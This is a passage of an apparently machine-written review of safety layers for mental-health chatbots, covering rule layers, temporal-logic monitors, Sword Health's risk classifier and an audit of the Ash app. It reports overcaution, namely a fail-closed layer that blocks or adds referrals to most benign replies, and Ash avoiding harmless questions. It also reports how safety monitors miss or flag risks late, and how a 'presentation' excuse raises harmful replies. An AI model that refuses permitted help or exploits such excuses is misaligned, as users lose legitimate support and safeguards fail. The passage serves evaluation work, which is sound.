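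A stricter definition of distress made the model less certain, so it did not reduce blocks as expected. In 56 conversations where the model had to apply the stricter definition, it left acute distress undetermined. In all 56, the code changed this to "yes", treated the exchange as a crisis and blocked the reply.

Because the facts and rules are separate, Lyu and colleagues could work out what caused the rise. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one outcome out of 500. Applying the old rules to the new facts raised the number of blocked replies from 30 to 74, and also using the new rules raised it to 80. Most of the extra blocks therefore came from rewording the questions to the model. Checking the rules with the solver couldn't have predicted this, because the questions aren't part of the solver's input.

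Only 56 of the 500 replies (11.2%) passed unchanged. These were different conversations from the 56 above. Another 364 received a referral line, 359 of them because the grade for distress or impairment was undetermined, as in the night-shift example. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the layer isn't ready for users.

The prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke overcaution, so ordinary messages might fare better. The instructions also don't specify whether a message that shows no distress should be graded "none" or "undetermined". Adding a sentence to specify this might prevent many of the referrals, but nobody has tested it.

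Lyu and colleagues also recalculated the 500 outcomes under two other policies. If the code treated undetermined facts as harmless, 471 replies would pass unchanged, 5 would receive a referral line and 24 would be blocked. If it sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a human, reviewers would have to read 431 of the 500, which few services could manage.

The team told both clinicians about these drawbacks, and both chose to keep the fail-closed policy. Their choice is hard to assess because there is no evidence that the policy catches any crisis the alternatives would miss. A developer could limit the policy to the four crisis signals and treat a missing distress grade as "none". On these prompts, that would remove the 359 referral lines but keep the 56 blocks, so the question about acute distress would still need rewording.

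In a live conversation, the chatbot could also ask a clarifying question, as HopeBot does when an answer is vague. The rule layer cannot do this because it evaluates each exchange separately and cannot wait for the next message.

### Rules for a whole conversation

Judging one exchange at a time also misses problems that build up. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as simulated conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis.

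Engineers have long used linear temporal logic to write rules about the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, adapt it to language models. A rule for a mental health chatbot might be: "Whenever the user shows signs of risk, do not offer an exercise until the user has answered the safety questions." In symbols:

□(risk → (¬exercise U assessed))

Here □ means "at every turn", → means "if, then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The three words are labels that a model or other software attaches to each turn. A program called a monitor reads the labels and keeps track of what the rule still requires:

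| Turn | What happens | Label | What the rule now requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user writes "I don't see the point any more", and the chatbot sympathises | risk | No exercise until the user has answered the safety questions |
| 2 | The user changes the subject to work | none | The same |
| 3 | The chatbot drafts an offer of a breathing exercise | exercise | The draft breaks the rule |

A check that covered only turn 3 would pass the draft, because it offers a harmless exercise to someone who had been talking about work. The monitor still has the requirement from turn 1, so code can block the draft. A state machine could enforce the same order, but a developer can add a temporal rule without redesigning the stages.

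Such rules can have gaps that aren't obvious. This one doesn't catch a chatbot that never asks the safety questions if it also offers no exercise, because the questions could still come later. The rule "after any sign of risk, the chatbot eventually gives a crisis contact" is even weaker, because a chatbot can't break it while the conversation is still going. The monitor would report it as neither satisfied nor violated. A crisis rule therefore needs a deadline, such as "in the same reply".

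Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, so it has the same weak point as the clinicians' rule base. They tested it with simulated agents that planned deliveries, cooked meals and did science experiments. When small models labelled each step and the monitor applied the rules, they found violations more accurately than much larger models that judged the whole record. The reference answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so a larger model that interpreted the English version of a rule differently would have been scored lower for it.

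A second experiment used artificial records in which labelling was trivial. The models had to determine whether one event had occurred and another had followed it. Smaller models began to lose accuracy when the events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models applied this simple rule well but lost accuracy in the same way on a more complex one. Many therapy conversations are longer than ten turns, so it makes sense to track earlier events in code.

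Alamdari and colleagues also used the monitor to prevent violations. Their software generated several continuations, looked three steps ahead and intervened if a violation seemed likely. It could choose a better continuation, remind the model of the outstanding requirement, or switch to a version of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every model and task, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in performance. In a mental health chatbot, the software could add "the user hasn't answered the safety questions" to the prompt as a reminder.

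Stricter enforcement is possible when the actions are easy to identify. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that applies temporal rules through constrained decoding and reports 100% compliance on its benchmarks. The rules govern agents' calls to other software, such as a request to issue a refund. Code can read these calls because they have a fixed form, unlike a user's message such as "I don't see the point any more."

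Work closer to therapy is at an early stage. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Yampaka and colleagues that represents mental health conversations as sequences of states and checks them against safety requirements based on experts' lists of risks. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026) turns features of therapy dialogues into a mathematical model of a session, then estimates how likely the session is to meet requirements for empathy. Its preliminary results suggest that the model fits the dialogues well, but guarantees about the model don't extend to what a chatbot will write to a patient.

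False alarms may also become a bigger problem over a conversation. Suppose the labelling model flags 5% of safe messages as risky, far fewer than the 39% in the test by Lyu and colleagues. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of 20 safe messages is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Under the example rule, a single false alarm would stop all exercises until the user had answered questions about suicide. Developers could require two signs of risk before the rule applies, but the chatbot would then respond later to a user who gave only one.

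## Sword Health's safety layer: adding an escalation protocol in mid-conversation

Sword Health, a health technology company, built a safety layer that acts before the chatbot drafts a reply, whereas Lyu and colleagues' rule layer checks the reply afterward. When Sword Health's layer detects that a user may be at risk, it adds instructions for handling the risk to the language model's prompt. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe the system and test it with two models in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*.

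### A classifier, a second check and a protocol

The layer starts with a risk classifier that reads each new message together with the whole conversation before it. It labels the message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the original classifier.

The safe category includes messages about past trauma or depression without suicidal thoughts, as well as figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work." Harm to others has its own category because it places different duties on clinicians, who may have to protect a person under threat or report child abuse.

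To produce training data, Farinhas and colleagues wrote about 300 scenarios with help from clinical experts and had language models play both patient and therapist. GLM-4.6, which had played the patients, then labelled each of 5,812 user messages five times, and the team kept the majority label. GLM-4.6 had access to the end of each conversation, whereas the classifier receives only what the user has written so far.

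For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled the ten psychologists' 1,134 messages. About 42 of the messages (3.7%) were unsafe. With the threshold set to catch 90% of those, the smaller MindGuard model flagged 4.1% of the safe messages, while Llama Guard 3 8B, the best general-purpose filter compared, flagged 6.6%. MindGuard would still raise about 45 false alarms against 38 correct flags, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

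Sword Health therefore added a second check, which it calls a pass-gate. A larger model, GPT-5-chat in the study, compares each flagged message and its context with a written escalation policy. It checks for current or future danger and rejects flags caused by metaphors, academic discussion or past events with no sign of present risk.

The pass-gate reduced false alarms more on general prompts than on mental health posts. On a public set of general prompts, it cut false alarms from 10% of safe messages to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell by only about one percentage point. On Reddit posts about mental health, false alarms fell only from 7.5% to 5.9%. The pass-gate receives only flagged messages, so it can't catch any that the classifier missed.

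If the pass-gate confirms the risk, code inserts an escalation protocol into the responding model's prompt. The self-harm version instructs the model to acknowledge what the user disclosed, state its concern openly, offer a crisis line such as 988 if danger seems imminent, and continue the conversation. If the signal is ambiguous, the model should ask a question before escalating. The software also tracks the risk over the next few turns so that the model doesn't restart the protocol with every message.

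These invented messages show how the parts are meant to work together:

| User's message | Classifier | Pass-gate | Effect on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This project is killing me" | Safe | Doesn't run | None |
| "I took an overdose at nineteen. I'm so glad I survived" | Self-harm | Rejects the flag | None |
| "They'd all cope fine without me" | Self-harm | Finds the risk unclear | Adds an instruction to ask what the user means |
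| "I've written the letters and picked the day" | Self-harm | Confirms the flag | Adds the full protocol |

### Inserted instructions or a fixed message

Other designs take the language model out of the conversation at this point. MIND-SAFE, an untested framework that Boit and Patil propose, uses keywords and a small classifier to give each message a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software shows crisis numbers or contacts a human therapist, and the message never reaches the model. The assistant that Vossen and colleagues tested bypassed ChatGPT in a similar way. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, Clare R also blocked further use of the app.

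A bypass lets clinicians approve every word of the message in advance, so the telephone number will be right and the model can't write something harmful during a crisis. But the user gets the same text whether they have a suicide plan or have made an ambiguous remark, and the software can't determine which.

Ni and Yang's concern about abrupt refusals also applies to a bypass that ends the conversation. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people often improve while talking to a crisis line and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

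Inserting a protocol lets the chatbot ask a question and continue the conversation, but it is a soft constraint because code only determines when the instructions enter the prompt, and the model can still follow them badly. A developer could combine the two designs by having code display the crisis number under the model's reply whenever the pass-gate confirms imminent danger.

Both designs fail in the same way when the classifier misses the risk. Areias and colleagues compared inserting a protocol with having no safety layer, not with the other design.

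### The test with simulated patients

The study used 200 patient profiles based on Reddit posts about mental health. Some patients were at risk of harming themselves, some of harming others, and some were safe. A language model played each patient in conversations with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and with GPT-5-chat, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

Every conversation began with the safety layer on. When the layer first confirmed a risk, the conversation split into two versions, and the responding model received the protocol in only one of them. Because the versions were identical up to that point, comparing them is much cleaner than comparing separate conversations.

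Removing duplicates and two failed runs left 662 transcripts. Five licensed psychologists from outside the company labelled them, with at least three assigned to each patient profile. They didn't know the study was comparing two conditions. When they found a risk, they also rated how the chatbot had handled it. The table shows the estimated probability of each rating.

| Rating of the response | Qwen3.5-27B, without → with layer | GPT-5-chat, without → with layer |
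|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 28.3% → 87.5% | 62.9% → 88.5% |
| Under-escalation | 63.9% → 4.3% | 31.5% → 6.2% |
| Over-escalation | 6.5% → 8.1% | 3.9% → 5.2% |
| No escalation | 1.3% → 0.1% | 1.6% → 0.1% |

Without the layer, the models rarely ignored a risk, but they often responded too weakly, for instance by mentioning a general resource and returning to ordinary conversation. The protocol corrected most of this and brought the two models to about the same level. The small increases in over-escalation could be due to chance.

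The improvement is well supported for Qwen, with a 95% credible interval of 39 to 74 percentage points. For GPT-5-chat, the interval runs from 7 to 50 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from modest to very large.

It is less clear how much the safety layer itself contributed, because the study didn't test a simpler chatbot with the same protocol in its system prompt from the first message and no classifier or pass-gate. Areias and colleagues cite other research in which more than a third of responses were inappropriate despite safety instructions in the system prompt. That makes it plausible that timing matters, but testing this would require comparing the two designs with the same models, patients and protocol.

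The rating scale also overlaps with the protocol. A chatbot scores higher for giving crisis resources and staying with the safety issue, and the inserted text includes instructions to do both. This overlap is reasonable because the scale and the protocol both come from clinical guidance, but it means the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

The psychologists also did not agree closely on what proper escalation was. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. All five had trained mainly in cognitive behavioural therapies, and a more varied group might have agreed even less. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different priority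 to safety, engagement and cultural context.

Agreement was lower still on whether the chatbot had preserved its rapport with the user (0.30). Qwen's rapport ratings improved with the safety layer, and GPT-5-chat's didn't change significantly. But the scale's lowest score covers chatbots that missed or mishandled the risk, so a model could gain points for rapport just by escalating properly.

Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which funded the study, and the tenth received an honorarium from the company. They have published the conversations, so other clinicians can check the ratings, but they have not published the code.

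The simulated patients are a more serious limitation. The model playing them had instructions to share the relevant parts of its backstory, whereas a real person may hint at suicide and then deny it. GPT-5-chat wrote the backstories, checked the flags and wrote about half of the replies. It may have recognised risks more easily in stories it had written itself.

### How late the flags came

Over whole conversations, the layer had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. For individual messages, sensitivity was 0.57 and specificity was 0.96. The figures differ because a conversation counts as flagged if the layer flags any message in it, even a late one.

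The next table compares the layer's first flag with the first message that any psychologist labelled unsafe. The number in the last row is 264 minus the sum of the others.

| Layer's first flag | Unsafe conversations, of 264 |
|---|---|
| Earlier than the psychologists' | 5 (1.9%) |
| On the same message | 146 (55.3%) |
| One message later | 37 (14.0%) |
| Two or more messages later | 55 (20.8%) |
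| Never | 21 (8.0%) |

In about a fifth of the unsafe conversations, the user received at least two ordinary replies after first showing signs of risk. If the user had mentioned having pills within reach, those replies could matter more than anything the chatbot wrote later.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the layer because it uses the earliest flag from any of several psychologists, who often disagreed about timing. When more than one psychologist found a risk in a conversation, they chose the same message 61% of the time and were more than one message apart 25% of the time. A fairer test would compare each psychologist with the rest of the panel in the same way to see how late a single human reader tends to be.

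The low sensitivity for individual messages may also overstate the problem, because the protocol stays active for a while after the layer confirms a risk. A later message that the classifier misses may therefore still get a careful reply.

Areias and colleagues found no decline in accuracy as conversations got longer, but only 47 of the 400 conversations run with the safety layer on had 19 turns or more. According to Morrin and colleagues, harmful conversations often last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, so it is uncertain how well it would handle a much longer history.

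### What the error rates mean in ordinary use

Two-thirds of the conversations in the test were unsafe, so about 92% of the layer's flags were correct. A real service would have far fewer people at risk. Suppose it handles 10,000 conversations and 1% of them, or 100, involve a real risk. With the same sensitivity and specificity:

at-risk conversations caught = 100 × 0.92 = 92

at-risk conversations missed = 100 − 92 = 8

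safe conversations flagged = 9,900 × 0.15 = 1,485

Only 92 of the 1,577 flags would be correct, or about one in 17. Specificity would have to rise from 85% to about 99% for half of the flags to be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of risk.

| Conversations at risk | Caught, of 10,000 | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66%, as in this test | 6,072 | 528 | 510 | 92% |
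| 25%, as in the MindGuard test | 2,300 | 200 | 1,125 | 67% |
| 1% | 92 | 8 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 0.15% | 14 | 1 | 1,498 | 1% |

The lowest rate comes from OpenAI's estimate, cited by Peart and colleagues, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate counts users, not conversations, so it is only a rough guide. An app for people with depression would have a higher rate.

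Sensitivity and specificity could also change outside the test. People who hint or hold back are harder to detect than simulated patients told to disclose, which would lower sensitivity. Specificity might rise, because many real conversations are about sleep or work and don't resemble a crisis. It was 98% on the general prompts mentioned earlier, which would mean 198 false alarms instead of 1,485. But those prompts were single messages, and in a 13-message conversation the classifier could make a mistake on any message.

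The type of false alarm matters too. All of the layer's self-harm flags were correct (100% precision), so the roughly 20 false alarms among the 136 safe conversations must have been for harm to others. Even with no false self-harm flags in 136 safe conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. That would be about 200 people in the example, far fewer than 1,485. The other falsely flagged users would get a reply that treats them as possibly violent or abusive, or as worried about someone else's safety.

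Some of the layer's apparent successes with harm to others are also doubtful. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if even one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, precision for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. Overall specificity fell to 0.70, which would double the false alarms in the example to 2,970. The layer's judgments tend to match those of the most cautious psychologist on the panel. That may be right when someone has made a threat, but the published specificity of 0.85 depends on letting one psychologist's judgment decide that a conversation is unsafe.

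The harm from these false alarms depends on what the system does next. A bypass would show 1,485 safe users a crisis message and lock some of them out of the app, while an inserted protocol might only ask many of them what they meant. This may be the best argument for Sword Health's design, but the study can't show how the chatbot treated safe users whom the layer had flagged, because the psychologists rated escalation only in conversations where they had found a risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the therapy chatbot Ash in live use, tells its LLM judge that safe users find a wrong flag "jarring and distressing".

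A small service can have clinicians review every alert. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered at least one alert from a deliberately sensitive classifier. Clinicians reviewed all the alerts and found nobody who met the criteria for a phone call. The pilot had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so a service open to everyone would probably have more alerts, including some for real emergencies.

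### Risk that builds up gradually

The classifier processes the whole conversation, but its output indicates whether the newest message calls for a change in handling. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss risks that emerge gradually. Over an hour, a student might mention that they aren't sleeping, have stopped eating properly and no longer go to classes. Each remark could be labeled safe, since the classifier is designed to treat symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts as safe.

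Language models without a safety layer have the same difficulty. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, the user either gave five warning signs in one message or scattered them through 21 turns of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The support workers also decided what a good response would be.

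In November 2026, Peart and colleagues reported results from more than 7,400 conversations. Four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded well enough in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when the signs were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. Both versions contained the same information, so most of the models failed to connect the signs when they were scattered. The Claude models' results show that this failure is avoidable.

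Clinicians also find it hard to recognise risk from a patient's latest contact. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

One proposed remedy is to let concern carry over from one turn to the next. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, tried this with simulated hospital patients after surgery. Every hour, a fixed formula turned the patient's vital signs into a risk score. In the simpler of two versions, the software combined that score with the concern left over from the hour before:

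new concern = 0.3 × current score + 0.7 × previous concern

With memory, concern rose and fell more smoothly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest hour-to-hour jump averaged 0.38 without memory and 0.13 with it. A nurse watching a screen could see how long concern had been rising. But patients did not get help earlier. The time between the first sign of concern and escalation was 2.5 hours without memory and 2.0 hours with it, and the software still escalated when concern crossed a fixed threshold of 0.6.

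This formula also wouldn't solve the problem of signs scattered across a chat, because it calculates an average. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so a series of moderate warnings never adds up to a serious one. A running total that fades over time would let such warnings accumulate. In this invented example, the total keeps 80% of its previous value and adds the new score.

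| User's message | Score | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was up all night again" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Not really eating either" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| "I've stopped answering my friends" | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| "I gave my brother my guitar. I won't need it" | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| "Anyway, can you fix this paragraph?" | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

With a threshold of 0.6, neither the individual scores nor the average would trigger anything. The running total crosses the threshold at the fourth message and stays above it when the user changes the subject.

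However, using a total creates a new kind of false alarm. If every message scored 0.15, perhaps because the user was describing ordinary stress, the total would cross 0.6 at the eighth message. When the total crosses the threshold, the chatbot should therefore first ask how the user is doing. Explicit statements of intent also need to skip the calculation, at least when it uses an average, because after a calm conversation a message with the maximum score of 1 would raise the average only to 0.3.

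Repeated flags are weaker evidence if they share a cause. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations and found that signs of risk tended to recur in the next reply and to appear together. It treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm and repeated detections as more informative. But a classifier that misreads a user's dark humour once will probably misread it again, and a running total would count both mistakes.

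A total also doesn't show the direction of the conversation. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* describes a person who first says that self-harm is the only way to stop their thoughts, then gradually starts to name alternatives. In another conversation, small talk drifts towards detailed descriptions of methods without any single exchange crossing a threshold. The first conversation might well have the higher total, even though that person is moving away from danger.

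## Ash: a risk classifier in live use

Sword Health tested its safety layer on simulated patients. Slingshot AI instead searched 20,000 conversations between real users and its chatbot, Ash, for signs of suicide or self-harm, and reported the results in *Beyond Simulations*.

Slingshot AI launched Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy", according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The app is free and for adults only. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a privacy study of 25 mental health apps, lists it with more than 50,000 Android downloads. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot states that Ash isn't built for crisis situations and refers people in crisis to 988. Some users still mention suicide or self-harm to it.

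### Two systems side by side

Ash's first safeguard is the conversational model itself. Slingshot trained it on de-identified psychotherapy data and then on expert-annotated examples, partly so that it would recognise risk and give crisis contacts in its own replies. A company slide illustrates the intended behaviour with a user who has just lost a job and a partner and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. A general-purpose chatbot names the building and gives its height, while Ash asks about thoughts of self-harm. This behaviour comes from training, so it isn't a runtime constraint.

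The second system is a separate classifier that monitors the user's messages, with no access to the model's replies or internal state. Like Sword Health's layer, it flags messages broadly in a first stage, then uses a slower language model to check the flags. If the second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis contacts and ways to reach human help, and the software monitors the model's output more closely for up to five turns. The model can't suppress or reword the banner, which may appear even while Ash carries on an ordinary conversation about, for example, a suicide attempt years ago.

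Running the two systems in parallel helps because a user goes without crisis contacts only if both fail. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of risky conversations and the model misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of cases. If the classifier also misses every case the model misses, both fail in 5%, which is no better than the model alone.

One user had invented a code for self-harm, with symbols for scars and suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. Red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in symbols and colours, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis contacts. Both systems might still miss a user who only hints, because they rely on the same words.

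### How the audit worked

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Each had at least three messages and came from a user who had agreed to share their data for research. The researchers ran an LLM judge four times on each conversation to classify whether it showed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm.

If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to trigger a review. This created more reviews than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

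| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, Ash's model gave crisis contacts | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Of these, nobody gave crisis contacts | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The total number of risky conversations is unknown, because clinicians didn't review the 456 that the classifier had caught. If all 456 were risky, the classifier missed 80 of the 536 risky conversations the judge found, or 15%. If some of the 456 were false alarms, it missed a larger share.

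The three conversations without crisis contacts all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone they knew but didn't mention a crisis line until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without giving any contacts, and the user later wrote that "the urge went away".

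The first version of *Beyond Simulations*, from January 2026, described these as edge cases, but the revised version counts them as failures. The third may have been a good response. The paper warns that judging safety by whether a reply contains a hotline can be misleading, but its main measure judges safety in much the same way.

### Five versions of the miss rate

The paper's main figure is a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. Clinicians found no risk in at least 264 of those 800 conversations, so this isn't the share of people at risk whom Ash failed. The paper's methods section defines the rate as a share of the conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk, which would be 3 in 80.

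For the revised version, the researchers gave clinicians 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without telling them what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found a risk in six, and Ash's model had given crisis contacts in all six. As in the Woebot trial, the true failure rate could be above zero even though no failures were found. Here it could be up to about 0.50% (3/600).

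| Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 conversations flagged by the judge | 0.38% |
| 3 | 536 risky conversations, if the classifier's 456 were all real | 0.56% |
| 3 | 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed | 3.8% |
| 0 | 600 random conversations | 0%, but possibly up to 0.50% |
| 0 | 6 risky conversations among the 600 | 0%, but possibly up to 46% |

The limit of 0.50% offers little reassurance because only 1% of the random conversations involved a risk. Even a chatbot that never gave anyone a crisis contact would fail in only 1% of all conversations. The last row is the relevant one for people at risk, but its six cases are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

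The random sample also suggests that the classifier performs worse than the 15% figure implies. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations were risky, there were about 200, and the classifier missed 80 of them, or 40%. The three failures would then be 1.5% of risky conversations. These estimates are rough because six risky conversations in a sample of 600 are consistent with about 75 to 430 in the whole set. But the classifier alone would clearly have left many people without crisis contacts.

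The judge had flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, and the researchers use this to estimate that Ash failed between 3 and 5.5 times in the 20,000. The estimate assumes that the judge finds the cases Ash missed as reliably as it finds others. Ash's own model had also recognised all six, so they were probably among the easier cases.

### Does the banner catch what the model misses?

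To find out whether the systems' errors are independent, one would need to know how often the model gave crisis contacts in conversations that the classifier had caught. The audit reports only half of this comparison:

| | Model gave crisis contacts | Model gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier caught the risk | not reported | not reported |
| Classifier missed the risk | 77 | 3 |

The missing number on the right matters most for judging the runtime constraint, because it is the number of people who got crisis contacts only because of the banner. The banner is essential if that number is large, but adds little if it is close to zero, since the trained model would then have given contacts to nearly everyone who got them. The researchers could fill in the table by having clinicians read the 456 conversations.

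The audit also doesn't report how often the banner appeared in safe conversations. The judge correctly passed 589 of the 594 safe conversations in the random sample (99.2% specificity), but users never see its decisions. The specificity of the classifier, which does affect users, is unpublished.

### The simulated tests

The same paper repeats four published safety tests on Ash and six general-purpose models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Newer models have since overtaken these. The researchers tested Ash's conversational model without the classifier, banner or extra monitoring, and they normally gave none of the models a system prompt.

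Two of the tests were too easy to separate the models. Nearly all the models refused plainly dangerous requests and resisted multi-turn attempts to extract information about suicide or self-harm. A third test used 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each repeated 100 times. The researchers then tried the prompts again with the excuse "This is for a presentation." GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful.

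| Harmful replies | Ash | Other models | Ash, with the excuse | Other models, with the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.4% | 8–44% | 10% | 11–58% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18–58% | 18% | 34–91% |
| Drugs | 9.9% | 4–54% | 8.8% | 36–78% |

Ash did better than the other models on most of these measures, although DeepSeek V3 gave fewer harmful replies to requests about drugs that included no excuse for asking. The comparison doesn't show how a general-purpose model would do with a careful system prompt and its own safety layer.

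Overall, 6.2% of Ash's replies were harmful without the excuse, about 16 times the 0.38% from the live audit. Most of the gap arises because 183 of the 187 harmful replies concerned eating disorders or drugs, which the audit didn't cover. On self-harm and suicide alone, the simulated figure is 0.4%, almost the same as the live one, but this is a coincidence because the test counted replies that gave dangerous information or made the behaviour seem normal, while the audit counted conversations without crisis contacts. A live reply that described a method of self-harm and then gave 988 as a crisis contact would have passed the audit.

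Every test prompt asked about something dangerous, whereas few live conversations involved any risk. Live users also had the classifier. The excuse raised Ash's rate of harmful replies about self-harm from 0.4% to 10%, so its live safety also depends on how often users try such excuses, which the audit didn't measure. The researchers could isolate the effect of the banner and monitoring by running the same prompts through the complete app.

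The remaining test used 30 questions about suicide to measure how often each model answered directly. Ash did so 11% of the time, compared with 19% to 68% for the others. Avoiding a direct answer is sensible when the question is about methods, but Ash also avoided harmless questions. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, compared with 74 to 100 for the other models. In the remaining attempts, Ash may have asked a question first or given a hotline instead. Clinicians didn't rate the answers, and the paper acknowledges that low directness could reflect indiscriminate avoidance.

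### Cases outside the audit's view

Only the random sample could catch cases that both the judge and the classifier missed. Clinicians found none among the 589 conversations that the judge hadn't flagged, but the full 20,000 could still contain about 100 such cases.

The judge's definition of risk may also cause it to miss cases. Under its instructions, a user's explicit denial of intent is strong evidence of safety, and the judge usually should not flag someone who denies intent and is seeking help, even if that person has passive thoughts of death. On the Columbia scale's primary care form, by contrast, a wish to be dead is enough for a referral. Insel (2026) points out in *Chatbot Safety* that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. The clinicians who read the random sample used the same definition as the routine review, so they could have missed the same cases.

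The sample also leaves out users who didn't agree to share their data, and these users may differ from the rest in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app. The three-message requirement excludes anyone who wrote a single message and left after the reply. The audit also doesn't report when the crisis contacts appeared, and it counts a conversation as a success even if they came many messages after the first sign of risk. The test of Sword Health's layer did measure this delay.

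Nobody knows what users did after they saw the banner. Insel writes that there is little evidence for showing people a crisis number. In the one study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through. The researchers didn't verify how many called, and Insel thinks the real number was much lower. The audit used de-identified transcripts with no follow-up, so it can't show whether anyone harmed themselves after a conversation, with or without a banner. Insel still finds the results reassuring, and he suggests that chatbots should connect people directly to crisis services, for instance with a navigator who books appointments.

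### Evidence from outside the company

Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot. The company also helped fund the research of a fifth, who is at New York University and declares no competing interests. The transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check the clinicians' labels. The code for the live safety system is also private.

No one appears to have published an independent test of how Ash handles crises. *What's on Your Mind?* is independent but examines privacy. ClearHealthCosts quotes a report by the news site STAT on an earlier study of 300 Ash users, conducted with researchers at New York University. The users' anxiety and depression improved, but the study had no control group, and experts called its safety evaluation rudimentary.

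Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* shows what an outside test could look like, although it didn't include Ash. Between January and April 2026, researchers posed as children and teenagers in more than 3,100 exchanges with several apps, and Stanford psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. Wysa, a consumer app, let users leave its suicide pathway after they denied risk once. In a simulated crisis, staff at Alongside and Sonar, two services used in schools, phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Human follow-up still depends on the service detecting the risk, and Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

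A similar test of Ash could use adult personas and include the classifier and banner. Testers would know which risks they had hidden in the conversation, so they could count the cases that every automated screen missed. Measuring how often such cases occur among real users would still require an audit.

Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026, and *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* surveyed Ash users about where they turned for support. The company had earlier blocked access in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy. According to Fortune (2025), it used a message in the app to urge Illinois users to email their legislators and to complain that the law shut out Ash but didn't stop the general chatbots that the law was aimed at.

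## ChatGPT: crisis messages in a general-purpose chatbot

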